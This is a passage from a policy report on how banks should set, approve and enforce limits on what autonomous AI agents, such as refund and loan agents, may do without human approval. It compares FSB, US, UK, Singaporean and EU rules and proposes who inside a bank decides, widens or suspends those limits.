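| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a lending return | Irreversible, with legal effect | Prohibited |
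| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Widen its own permissions | Irreversible, and adds risk | Prohibited |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Multiplies other risks | Prohibited |

Some entries, such as requesting a credit file, take judgement. In some countries, a formal credit check leaves a mark that other lenders can see and may lower the applicant's score. This boundary therefore requires consent and allows only one request, although the request looks like reading and its class suggests no side effects.

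Now suppose the bank wants customers to get their money faster and changes one entry, A9. The agent may pay out a loan once an officer has approved the payment. The tier is still T2, since a person still approves every material action, and an inventory that recorded only tiers would show no change. Nearly everything else in the boundary has to change:

- The ban on moving money gives way to narrower bans on paying anyone but the applicant, paying more than the approved sum and paying twice.
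- The bank can no longer count on reversing mistakes, so the new controls must work before the money leaves. The payment system should reject any sum or account that differs from the approved one, and stop at a daily total.
- The officer's screen must show the amount and the receiving account as well as the application record.
- The domain now has a higher cost of failure and a new kind of difficult case, such as an applicant whose account details change just after approval.
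- The old test results cover no payments, so the bank needs new ones. Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily treat the existing Profile as void once a firm adds a more consequential class of action.

Suppose the agent handles 40 applications a day and a tired officer approves everything. Before the change, the worst day would leave 40 wrong records to correct. After it, the agent could send out 40 × $25,000 = $1 million in a day. A daily cap of $300,000 would cut that loss by 70%. The cap is part of *C*, so nobody would find it by looking up the tier.

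### Objections to the format

Hsu and colleagues circulated the Profile in September 2026 as a working draft, with illustrative examples but no completed Profile of a real agent. They had not yet tested whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words, which is their first measure of success. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, asks for shared conventions on the same four axes. This is not independent support, because MLCommons is developing the Profile and Hsu co-chairs its financial working group.

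One of the paper's examples suggests that reviewers will find it hard to agree on an agent's tier. Hsu and colleagues place the money-laundering alert agent at T2 because it works through an alert from end to end and an analyst approves the result. Yet the agent may only read, analyse, draft and recommend, and they define T0 as an agent that can only read or suggest, so a careful reviewer could defend either tier. The scale combines how many steps an agent takes with whether it can change anything, and these point to different tiers when an agent completes many steps but cannot act on the results.

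Level 1 Profiles may also take too much effort to create and maintain. Hsu and colleagues expect them to be inexpensive because software would compile most of each one, but they have not measured the cost and would reconsider the plan if it proved too high. Suppose, as a rough example, that a bank has 125 agents and spends two working days on each Profile. The work would take 250 days, or more than a year for one person. If each agent then needed half a day every month, upkeep would occupy about three people full time.

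Banks seem to want something less demanding. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* reports that two US banking associations asked for voluntary documents, scaled to risk, which they compare to a nutrition label. JPMorgan Chase opposes a uniform set of controls for all agents. The Profile is compatible with that position because it records the controls a firm has chosen and checks that they exist. A bank that finds the full format too demanding could write out *S*(*D*) for every agent that can change an account, and add the signatures and formal assurance levels later.

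The Profile is also limited to operational reliability. A loan agent could stay inside its boundary on every application and still recommend worse terms to one group of customers than to another, so the bank needs a separate check for fairness.

The hardest objection is to the origin of the tiers. Hsu and colleagues adapted them partly from SAE J3016, the engineering standard for levels of driving automation. They acknowledge that agents can do far more kinds of things than carry passengers between two points, which is why they use four axes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also adapts the driving levels, for business software, and warns that the transfer "is not mechanical". It replaces the road conditions a car can handle with the domain in which a policy is valid, and replaces bringing the car to a safe condition with rollback, which returns the system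 to an earlier stable state.

Rollback can correct a wrong entry in a loan file, but it cannot recover a loan that the borrower has already spent. Stopping is not always safe either. If a card-fraud system halts, the bank must let every payment through, decline every payment or fall back on simpler rules, and each choice harms someone. The bank should therefore write down what happens if the agent stops halfway through each permitted action, rather than set a single fallback for the whole tier. A half-filled application can wait in an officer's queue. If the agent has sent a payment instruction and received no confirmation, nobody should send it again until staff have checked whether the money left.

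## What supervisors require and what they leave to the firm

As of December 2026, none of the main rules and guidance on AI in finance sets a sum that a firm's own agent may pay or move without approval, so a bank has to choose the amounts in its agent's operating boundary itself. Most of the guidance tells firms to set their own limits. Some older laws go further and restrict certain automated decisions or require firms to set financial thresholds before their software acts.

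An authority can penalise a firm for breaking a binding rule. Guidance describes what a supervisor expects, or what it thinks well-run firms do. In practice, the difference is often smaller than this distinction suggests. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), for example, cannot fine a bank for departing from its guidelines, but it can consider the departure when assessing how risky the bank is.

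| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Limit on what an agent may do alone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB sound practices | No | Firm should fix triggers for approval | Final version October 2026 |
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | No | Silent; agents are out of scope | April 2026 |
| UK Mills Review | No | Fixes none; it advises the regulator | 2026 |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes | Silent | In force since July 2023 |
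| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | No, but they inform supervision | Firm sets its risk appetite and controls | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | No | Firm should choose the points for approval | January 2026 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes | Restricts a type of decision | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Requires human oversight; fixes no amount | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
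| EU payment authentication rules | Yes | Fix amounts, but for customers' payments | In force since September 2019 |
| US market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Yes | Broker must fix thresholds for orders | Adopted 2010 |

### The FSB's sound practices

The FSB published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October 2026. In DIGIT's list, four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern individual AI systems and cover risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

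The FSB's final version is firmer about agents than its June draft. The draft listed defining which actions need human approval among the steps that some institutions take. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. It attributes the change to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and agents' distinct risks. DIGIT reports that the FSB also revised the passages on documentation, transparency and third-party risk.

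The FSB first offered autonomy thresholds as an example. It now recommends that firms have them, but leaves each firm to decide where to set them.

Human oversight is the subject of Sound Practice 10. In the draft's wording, firms implement oversight that is "appropriate and effective" given a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. For oversight to be meaningful, the people doing it need the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. The draft describes six common forms:

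- *Human-in-the-loop.* A person approves every decision.
- *Human-on-the-loop.* A person steps in periodically or when necessary, for example when a chatbot detects that a customer is frustrated.
- *AI-in-the-loop.* Software helps people to monitor the system, and people respond to its alerts.
- *Human-in-command.* People decide how much autonomy the system has and set its guardrails. The FSB aims this form at highly autonomous AI, such as agents.
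- *Kill switch.* People can halt the system, or hand its work back to staff in stages.
- *Contestability.* Customers can appeal against an outcome, such as a refused loan.

A firm would normally combine several of these. For the refund agent, human-in-command means choosing the ceiling. The bank might use human-in-the-loop for refunds above the ceiling and human-on-the-loop for those below it. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses would need contestability, since neither arrangement is aimed at refusals.

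The draft also suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form to another, based on performance or user requests. If the refund agent's error rate rose, for instance, the bank could go back to approving every refund. The draft warns about reviewers who approve everything without changes, which would undermine any limit that depends on approval.

The draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation for transactions "above a certain value" but gave no figure, and neither Reuters nor DIGIT reports one in the final version. The phrase also appears to describe single transactions, so a firm that wants to limit the total has to add its own cumulative ceiling.

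The FSB also expects practices to be proportionate, with more robust ones at large, complex and highly connected institutions and in critical functions. So a small lender and a global bank could run the same agent under quite different controls, and both could say that they follow the practices.

The practices do not bind a firm, and following them does not excuse it from local law. The law firm Linklaters notes in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* that supervisors may still come to use them as a yardstick. A bank without written triggers would then probably have to explain their absence to an examiner, but the examiner could not use the practices to show that the bank's $500 ceiling should have been $300.

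### The United States: agents outside the main guidance

US banks have long managed their statistical models under supervisory guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. The April 2026 revision of that guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. It contains no limits on agents and no expectation that banks set their own.

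The exclusion can leave a single task only partly covered. A lending agent built on a language model may call an ordinary credit-scoring model as a tool. The guidance would seem to cover the score but not the agent's decision about what to do with it, although that decision could do just as much harm.

Older consumer law still applies. When a customer disputes an electronic transfer from a bank account, Regulation E generally gives the bank 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account. A bank that finds no error must send the customer a written explanation. Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. An agent may still refuse a refund or a loan under these rules, but refusals are harder to delegate than payments because the bank must be able to explain each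 refusal.

The Federal Reserve's leadership does not appear eager to add detailed requirements. Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). She also chairs the FSB committee that received the industry's comments on the draft practices, so this preference for flexibility probably has some influence internationally.

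The gap in SR 26-2 may give banks freedom, but it also removes a form of protection. A bank can't defend an agent's limit by showing an examiner that it followed the guidance, as it can with an ordinary model. It has to make its own case that the limit was sensible, and it may not learn whether the examiner agrees until after something has gone wrong.

### The United Kingdom: approval of every action is unrealistic

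Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. If a bank's agent handled 10,000 disputes a day and a person took three minutes to check each one, the checks would take 500 hours, or the full working day of about 70 people.

Without Breeden's statement, a cautious bank might assume that supervisors will accept nothing less than approval of every action. But Breeden did not specify which actions can go ahead without approval, and a speech cannot authorise a particular agent. A bank that dropped a check because of the statement would still have to justify the decision with its own evidence.

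The Mills Review advises the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and places no requirements on UK firms. It could influence later rules, but the FCA would ordinarily have to consult before making them.

The binding requirement is more general. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. The duty covers these outcomes whether a person or an agent made the decision. A bank using the refund agent therefore has to look for wrongful refusals as well as refunds it should not have paid. UK rules on senior managers' accountability also apply to this work, so named people may have to answer for how the firm did it.

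### Singapore: guidelines now, more on agents later

Singapore has gone further than the US or the UK in writing down what it expects. MAS issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the MAS guidelines apply to every financial institution and explicitly cover AI agents.

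The MAS guidelines ask a firm's board and senior management to set a clear risk appetite, along with policies and procedures, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Each firm then judges how best to meet these expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use. In effect, the guidelines ask for limits in general terms without specifying one for an agent. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) notes that firms are responsible for AI in the services they deliver even when another company developed or operates it.

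MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability a year later. A bank that launches an agent in January 2027 will have run it for 21 months before all of them apply. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, so the expectations may change again before they fully apply.

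Firms can also draw on voluntary guidance. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook that it had developed with 24 financial and other firms. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, covers all industries. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also recommends that they choose checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, such as one that is high-stakes or irreversible. Like the FSB, it asks firms to set limits on what an agent may do alone but lets them decide what those limits are.

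Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that the digital ministry considers existing guidelines enough to cover agents for now, but is reviewing the safeguards in case that changes.

MAS is also addressing agents that belong to customers. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) describes a framework of safeguards that the authority was developing with industry in July. In November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "Know Your Agent" protocol, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Benicia Tan, 2026). The protocol would give a bank trusted information about an outside agent's identity, authority and mandate, and the bank would then decide which transactions to allow. Chia advised people against giving personal agents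 their login details, because there is "insufficient assurance of safety".

The protocol addresses the trouble US banks reportedly had telling whether a customer had directed an outside agent. With reliable information, a bank could limit one customer's agent to checking a balance and let another's pay household bills up to a set sum, though the bank would still have to choose that sum.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) has so far published analysis of agentic AI but no requirements. Its paper *Frontier and agentic AI* has a chapter on authority that distinguishes between what an agent is capable of, what its access permits and what the firm intends it to do. The paper explicitly states that it does not create or signal any supervisory requirement.

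### The European Union: limits on kinds of decision

EU law comes closest to specifying what an automated system may not do alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, other law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

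Article 22 sets a threshold by type of action, based on the action's effect on the person. A bank that let its agent refuse only very small loans might therefore still fall under it.

A bank may still be subject to EU limits on automated decisions if it calls the agent's output a recommendation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who almost always accepts an agent's proposed refusals may not count as a human decision-maker. The ruling concerned a score from an outside company, so it is less certain how far it applies to a bank's own agent.

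The EU AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The duties may well cover a lending agent and probably would not cover a card-refund agent, but the Act doesn't set a numerical limit for either.

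Other EU law does set numerical limits. The payment authentication rules state when a customer may pay without strong authentication, such as a password combined with confirmation on a phone. The exemption for contactless cards combines a limit on each payment with a cumulative limit. Each payment can be at most €50, and since the last strong authentication, either the total must stay within €150 or there must have been no more than five such payments.

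For online card payments, the same rules tie the ceiling to the payment firm's record. A firm whose risk analysis judges a payment to be low-risk may skip strong authentication up to an amount that depends on its fraud rate:

| Fraud rate no higher than | Largest exempt payment |
|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

A firm must stop using an exemption if its fraud rate stays above the relevant level for two quarters in a row. The rules govern customers' payments and don't cover what a bank's refund agent may do, but they show that an authority can publish amounts, link them to measured results and withdraw the wider limit when results worsen. This is easier for card payments than it would be for most agent tasks, because there are a great many card payments and firms count fraud in a similar way.

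### A precedent from automated trading

The US market access rule requires firms to set thresholds but lets them choose the numbers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2010 because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, sometimes without the broker checking them first. Computers could send orders far faster than anyone could read them, and the broker was responsible for the resulting trades.

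Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, a broker with access to a market must have controls that are reasonably designed to do several things before an order goes out:

1. Reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold.
2. Reject orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is outside set parameters, or because they duplicate earlier orders.
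3. Block orders that would break regulatory requirements, or that come from people without authority to trade.

The controls must generally be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Most of this would transfer to an agent. A capital threshold works like a cumulative ceiling, and a maximum order size like a per-action ceiling. The requirement for direct control would stop a bank that rents its agent from leaving control of the payment cap to the supplier. EU rules on algorithmic trading are similar and also require a limit on the number of messages a system sends, which corresponds to a rate threshold.

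Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show why a rule needs to cover how a threshold works as well as whether it exists. On 1 August, faulty software at the US broker sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automated control that could stop the orders. Enforcing that limit would have prevented most of the damage. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

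The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check an order's price and quantity in a fraction of a second, whereas a wrongful loan refusal has no comparable number and a firm may take months to discover it. The rule also leaves brokers to decide what threshold is appropriate, so it does more to ensure that they consider the threshold carefully than that they get it right. Even so, a supervisor could adopt the rule's structure for agents that move money, and would not first have to settle what every firm's ceiling should be.

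### The dispute over a common standard

Financial firms mostly want to set these limits themselves. In its letter to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase asks for room to calibrate controls to each use. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, argues in its own letter, GFMA (2026), for a principles-based and proportionate approach, and opposes applying the practices prescriptively. Hsu and colleagues address a different concern, arguing that without a shared format for describing agents and their limits, outsiders cannot compare one firm with another.

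These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a standard can set the limits themselves or only how firms report them. Suppose Bank A lets its agent pay refunds of up to $200 each with no daily cap, while Bank B allows up to $2,000 each but caps the daily total at $100,000. If each agent can handle 5,000 refunds a day, Bank A could lose $1 million in a day, while Bank B could lose only $100,000 despite its higher limit per refund.

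The example supports the firms' objection to a uniform ceiling, since a supervisor that capped every refund at $200 would have restricted the safer bank without affecting the other. It also supports Hsu and colleagues, because nobody could have known this without comparing the two banks' limits in the same terms.

Firms have other good arguments for discretion. They know how often they can recover a mistaken payment and which customers would suffer from a delay. The models change so quickly that a number in a rule may be out of date within a year. A uniform public threshold would also reveal a figure that firms have good reason to keep from fraudsters. Fewer of these objections apply to a common format, particularly if firms share the completed form only with supervisors.

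Giving firms discretion has also worked poorly in a closely related area, bank capital. International rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and so how much capital they need. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets those rules, compared how 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. The differences could move some outlying banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. In 2017 the committee agreed that a bank's models may not reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what a standard method would give.

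Banks had a financial reason to choose models that let them hold less capital, and they have a similar reason to choose limits that need fewer reviewers. Supervisors could measure the gap only because they had given every bank the same cases. They could try this with agents, for example by asking ten banks to run the same 500 invented disputes and report which ones their agents would have settled alone. The banks would need to record their results in the same way, but they could still set different limits.

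Stephen T, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, proposes another approach, which is to turn the practices into controls that an examiner can test. One such control is tested deactivation, or proof that a firm can switch an agent off. An examiner could ask when the firm last ran the test and how long the agent took to stop. The firm could still design its own switch, but the examiner would be able to find out if it had only described one. The test would not help an examiner judge whether the agent's normal limit was too high.

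### Whether agents are "synthetic employees"

A related disagreement is over what firms should compare agents to when setting these limits. The FSB dropped the "synthetic employees" comparison, which JPMorgan had opposed, from the final version of its practices. According to Reuters, the final version instead asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

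Comparing agents to employees was useful because it prompts a bank to give each agent an identity, a supervisor, a defined job and a process for removing its access when the job ends. A bank can do all of this without calling the agent an employee, and the draft recommended individual identifiers and minimum access as separate measures. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, Mannix (2026) keeps the comparison but reverses its usual implication, arguing that risk managers should be more adversarial because generative AI is uncertain.

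The choice of analogy affects how a bank would raise a limit. If a loan officer makes sound decisions for a year on loans of up to $50,000, that judgement will probably carry over to loans of $100,000, so a manager may reasonably raise the officer's limit. An agent with an equally good year may have succeeded because its cases were all familiar. If it does not reason as the officer does, the bank should test it on larger and less familiar loans before giving it the same increase.

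## Who inside the firm decides

A manager who raises a loan officer's limit usually knows the officer, the loans and how much the bank is prepared to lose. With an AI agent, no one person is likely to know all of this. If the agent issues refunds, the disputes department knows the customers, the developers know how the agent works, and the board has decided how much risk to accept. The bank therefore has to settle which decisions each of them may make.

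### From the board to the payment system

Most large financial firms divide risk control into "three lines": business units manage the risks they take, an independent risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks that both do their work. The FSB's June draft applies this model to AI and calls it essential that audit, risk management and testing stay separate from development teams.

The board sets the risk appetite, which the FSB defines as the total level and types of risk a firm is willing to assume to achieve its objectives. The draft suggests that boards consider AI when setting it and name any uses they prohibit, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. The final October version also refers to risk appetite, according to DIGIT.

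For the refund agent, the chain of decision might run like this:

1. The board accepts losses of up to $1 million a year from automated payments to customers, and forbids agents to close accounts.
2. A committee of senior managers turns this into classes of permitted action. It lets the refund agent credit an existing customer's account but not refuse a claim, and allots it $200,000 of the $1 million.
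3. The business owner, here the head of card disputes, proposes that the agent pay refunds of up to $250 without approval.
4. The independent risk function challenges the proposal. It finds that the test cases include few refunds above $150, and agrees only to that amount.
5. Staff who run the payment system enter the limit.
6. Internal audit later checks that the limit in the system matches the approved one, that the people who approved it had the authority to do so, and that the challenge was a real one.

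A later change starts at the step it affects. The head of disputes can propose raising the $150 limit to $200. A request to let the agent refuse claims goes to the committee, because it would add a class of action. Only the board can raise the $1 million limit.

The chain works badly if the board is vague. A statement that the bank has "a low appetite for AI risk" gives the committee nothing to divide among agents, so whoever proposes a number makes the first real decision about risk. The board also depends on what managers show it. The FSB's examples of useful reports cover failures and audit findings as well as hours saved and staff uptake. A board that saw only the hours saved would probably conclude that the limits were too tight.

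### Three ways to divide the decision

Firms can still differ in how much they let the business owner do alone. The FSB draft accepts centralised, decentralised and hybrid arrangements without favouring any.

The most decentralised option lets the owner decide within a band. The committee might fix a band of $50 to $300 for every agent that pays refunds, and each owner could choose any limit inside it and change it the same day. The FSB credits decentralised models with flexibility and knowledge of the business. If an airline goes bankrupt on a Friday, for example, the head of disputes will know by the afternoon which claims are about to arrive and which are easy to verify. The drawback is that the committee sets the band before seeing the particular agent, so an untried agent gets the same band as a proven one.

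A central AI committee could instead make every decision. It would apply consistent standards and may notice when two departments ask for authority over the same customers' accounts, but it would be slow. If a bank has 125 agents and each needs four limit changes a year, the committee would have to make 500 decisions, or about 42 at each monthly meeting. At ten minutes per decision, each meeting would last seven hours, and members would soon start approving recommendations without scrutinizing them.

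According to the FSB, some banks reduce this load by certifying a reusable agent once for use within defined boundaries. But those boundaries have to be wide enough for every department that reuses the agent, or the committee will still have to review the extra requests.

Under the third arrangement, the risk function examines the particular agent and sets a ceiling, and the owner sets the limit within it. If the ceiling is $200, the head of disputes might start the limit at $100, raise it to $150 after a good month and lower it again when a new type of fraud appears, all without asking for approval. The owner can change the limit almost as quickly as under the first arrangement, but people who gain nothing from a higher limit decide the maximum.

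When the risk function sets the ceiling, it makes part of a decision it is supposed to challenge, and only internal audit is left to criticise the ceiling. The owner also has an excuse, because a loss just under the ceiling can look like the risk function's mistake. It helps if the owner still has to propose the ceiling and give reasons for it, and if someone else in the risk function reviews it later.

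The third arrangement seems best for an agent that moves money, because a ceiling set too high can cause irrecoverable losses. A band is probably enough for an agent that drafts summaries. None of the firms whose disclosures appear above has published results that would allow a comparison of the arrangements, so the choice rests on argument and on experience with older kinds of limit.

### Keeping the ceiling away from the developers

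Aldridge and Krawciw argue that someone independent of the development team should set and review both the per-action and the cumulative ceiling, because these ceilings reflect how much risk the institution will tolerate. The developers know the software best, and they may know that the agent understands 98% of customers' messages, but they can't determine from that how much the bank should be willing to lose on the other 2%.

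They compare this to investing, where the people who believe in an idea should not also approve how much a fund borrows to back it. Their example is Situational Awareness, a $45 billion fund that had to cut its borrowing under pressure. They argue that no single decision there was unreasonable on its own and that the damage came from the total exposure. Someone convinced of an idea will tend to see more borrowing as more profit, and a team proud of its agent may similarly see a low limit as an insult to its work.

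One objection is that outsiders know the process less well and slow it down. A risk officer who has never worked in disputes may worry about a $400 refund that the merchant has already agreed to repay, and miss a run of $40 refunds that all go to the same fraudster. Each question the officer asks also takes up the developers' time, and customers wait longer for a service that might already be good enough.

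This reply has some merit, but it mostly supports involving the developers, which Aldridge and Krawciw do not rule out. In one passage they say only that the team responsible for the agent's conversational quality should not be the *sole* owner of the ceiling. The developers can supply the test results and explain the failures, and the head of disputes can explain the merchants. Under the FSB draft, the independent staff should also be skilled enough to challenge effectively. If a bank's risk officers cannot follow the evidence, the bank should train them or hire others, because handing the decision to the developers would leave no one to challenge it.

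Delay is a more serious problem, and a bank can limit it with a deadline. If the risk function has not answered a proposal within ten working days, for example, the proposal could go to the committee. It should not take effect automatically, because limits would then change without the risk function's approval whenever it was too busy to answer in time.

### Who gains and who pays

The head of disputes also has a stake in where the limit is set. Suppose the bank accepts their proposal to raise the ceiling from $100 to $300, and the agent then settles 1,000 more refunds a week without review. At $5 a review, the disputes department saves $5,000 a week. But if reviewers would have stopped 30 of those refunds, worth $200 each on average, the bank loses $6,000. The change costs the bank $1,000 a week overall, but the head of disputes sees a $5,000 gain because the bank charges the $6,000 loss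 to the fraud department.

The bank could correct this part of the problem by charging those losses to the disputes department. Harm to customers is harder to charge to anyone, and wrongful refusals may even improve the department's figures.

Aldridge and Krawciw find the same imbalance in software that blocks suspected fraud. A missed fraud appears on a loss statement, while the harm from declining an honest customer's payment is diffuse, delayed and often left out of what the software optimises. In a simulation with invented data, they counted a wrongful decline as one-tenth as costly as a missed fraud. At that ratio, the software should decline any payment with more than about a 9% chance of being fraudulent (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If they had counted it as half as costly, the threshold would have been about 33% (0.5 ÷ 1.5). Whoever chooses the ratio therefore sets an autonomy threshold, even if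 the firm doesn't call it one, and Aldridge and Krawciw want it approved by a function separate from the team responsible for accuracy.

The simulation also shows how an owner could miss the harm while watching the usual figures. Partway through, the software began to treat one group of customers as riskier for no good reason. The share of honest payments wrongly declined rose from 11% to 25% in that group and fell to 5% for everyone else. The overall decline rate stayed at about 12.5% and fraud losses barely moved, so neither measure revealed the problem. An owner whose bonus depended on those two measures would have had no reason to look further, although the simulation used invented data and cannot show how often this happens.

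The risk function has the opposite bias, because it takes the blame for losses and gets little credit for savings. If reviewers would have stopped only 10 of the 1,000 refunds, the higher ceiling would cost $2,000 a week and save $5,000, but a cautious risk officer might still refuse it. The owner therefore needs a right of appeal to the committee, and the risk function should have to give its reasons in writing.

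The committee may not be neutral either. The FSB describes large financial groups that have set productivity and cost targets for AI adoption. If most of the committee's members have such targets, an appeal against the risk function will usually succeed. At least one member should be responsible for customer outcomes and have no stake in adoption.

### The person who answers for the agent

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. Rulings like this settle who pays the customer, but someone inside the firm must still answer for letting the software act.

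The UK's Senior Managers Regime is the clearest example of a regulator making that responsibility personal. It has covered banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A manager who had asked for evidence, recorded the reasons for a limit and acted on warnings would have a defence.

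In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 after TSB's 2018 move to a new computer system went badly wrong. The authority found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly. The case did not involve AI, but a bank that rents the model that runs its refund agent also depends on a supplier. The responsible manager would probably need to show more than the supplier's assurance that an update was safe.

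It is less clear which manager that would be. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm has to assign it. The head of retail banking, the chief operating officer and the chief risk officer could each reasonably believe that one of the others was responsible for the refund agent. The Mills Review recognised that the regime will come under more pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them, according to Freshfields (2026). It still left the regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects clarification on autonomous AI. Members of the industry body TheCityUK also want clarity, particularly where complex supply chains and unregulated technology companies are involved, according to its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. A bank launching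 an agent now should write the agent into one manager's statement of responsibilities rather than wait for the regulator to choose.

JPMorgan Chase's letter to the FSB separates accountability from oversight. Accountability means that an identifiable person owns the system, its approved use, its controls and the material actions taken through it. Oversight covers the ways people and software monitor, challenge and intervene, such as alerts, sampling and approval steps. Many people can share oversight of the refund agent, but if they also share accountability, each can assume that somebody else has checked the limit.

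The distinction also protects junior staff. An employee who monitors the agent's alerts helps oversee it, but did not decide that it could pay $150 without asking and should not be blamed for that decision. A manager cannot be truly accountable for the agent without the power to suspend it. JPMorgan recommends keeping records that show who authorised a material action, within what scope, and how the authority changed over time. A manager would need the same records to prove that the steps taken were reasonable.

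Sprung (2026), in *Governance Before Action*, goes further and argues that human accountability works best when people design the rules and handle the cases those rules refer to them. On this view, the important human decision about the refund agent is approving its ceiling, which covers thousands of refunds that nobody will read. Sprung has an interest in this conclusion, having founded a company whose prototype enforces such rules and applied for a patent on the design. Still, it seems right that a firm should give much more attention to approving a ceiling than to approving any single refund.

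### Decision rights for the refund agent

Widening an agent's authority should require approval from more people than narrowing it. If the head of disputes raises the refund ceiling by mistake, the firm may lose money it can't recover, whereas lowering it by mistake leaves employees with more refunds to check and makes some customers wait. This holds only if a person handles the cases above the new ceiling. If the agent refused them instead, the change would look like a lower limit but would give the agent a power to refuse refunds that the committee had withheld.

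Suspending an agent should be easier still. The employee on duty overnight should be able to stop it without first finding a senior manager, and should face no penalty for a false alarm made in good faith. Restarting the agent counts as widening its limits, so the person who stopped it cannot restart it alone. Aldridge and Krawciw similarly propose that an agent that breaches its cumulative ceiling should not act alone again until after a policy review.

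An exception is a wider limit with an end date. After the airline's bankruptcy, the bank might let the agent refund verified tickets of up to $600 for two weeks, with a separate cap on the total. Exceptions are risky because the people asking for them are under pressure and can usually make a persuasive case. Limits also become less effective when a firm treats breaches as routine, as JPMorgan did before its "London Whale" trading losses in 2012. Each exception should therefore expire automatically, and a second request for the same exception should go through the full process for widening the limit.

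The table shows one possible division of these rights under the third arrangement. This division works only if the payment system enforces it. If a developer can edit the cap directly, the developer in effect holds the right to raise it, even if the policy assigns that right to someone else.

| Who | Widen | Narrow | Suspend | Grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Risk appetite and prohibitions | Yes | Yes | No; it must change the appetite openly |
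| AI committee | New classes of action; appeals over the ceiling | Yes | Yes | Above the ceiling, for up to 30 days, after hearing the risk function |
| Risk function | The ceiling, if the owner proposes it | Yes, at once | Yes | No; it advises the committee |
| Head of card disputes | The working limit, up to the ceiling | Yes, at once | Yes | No; may request one |
| Development team | No; supplies evidence | No; may propose it | Yes, on finding a fault | No |
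| Employee on duty | No | No | Yes, at once | No |
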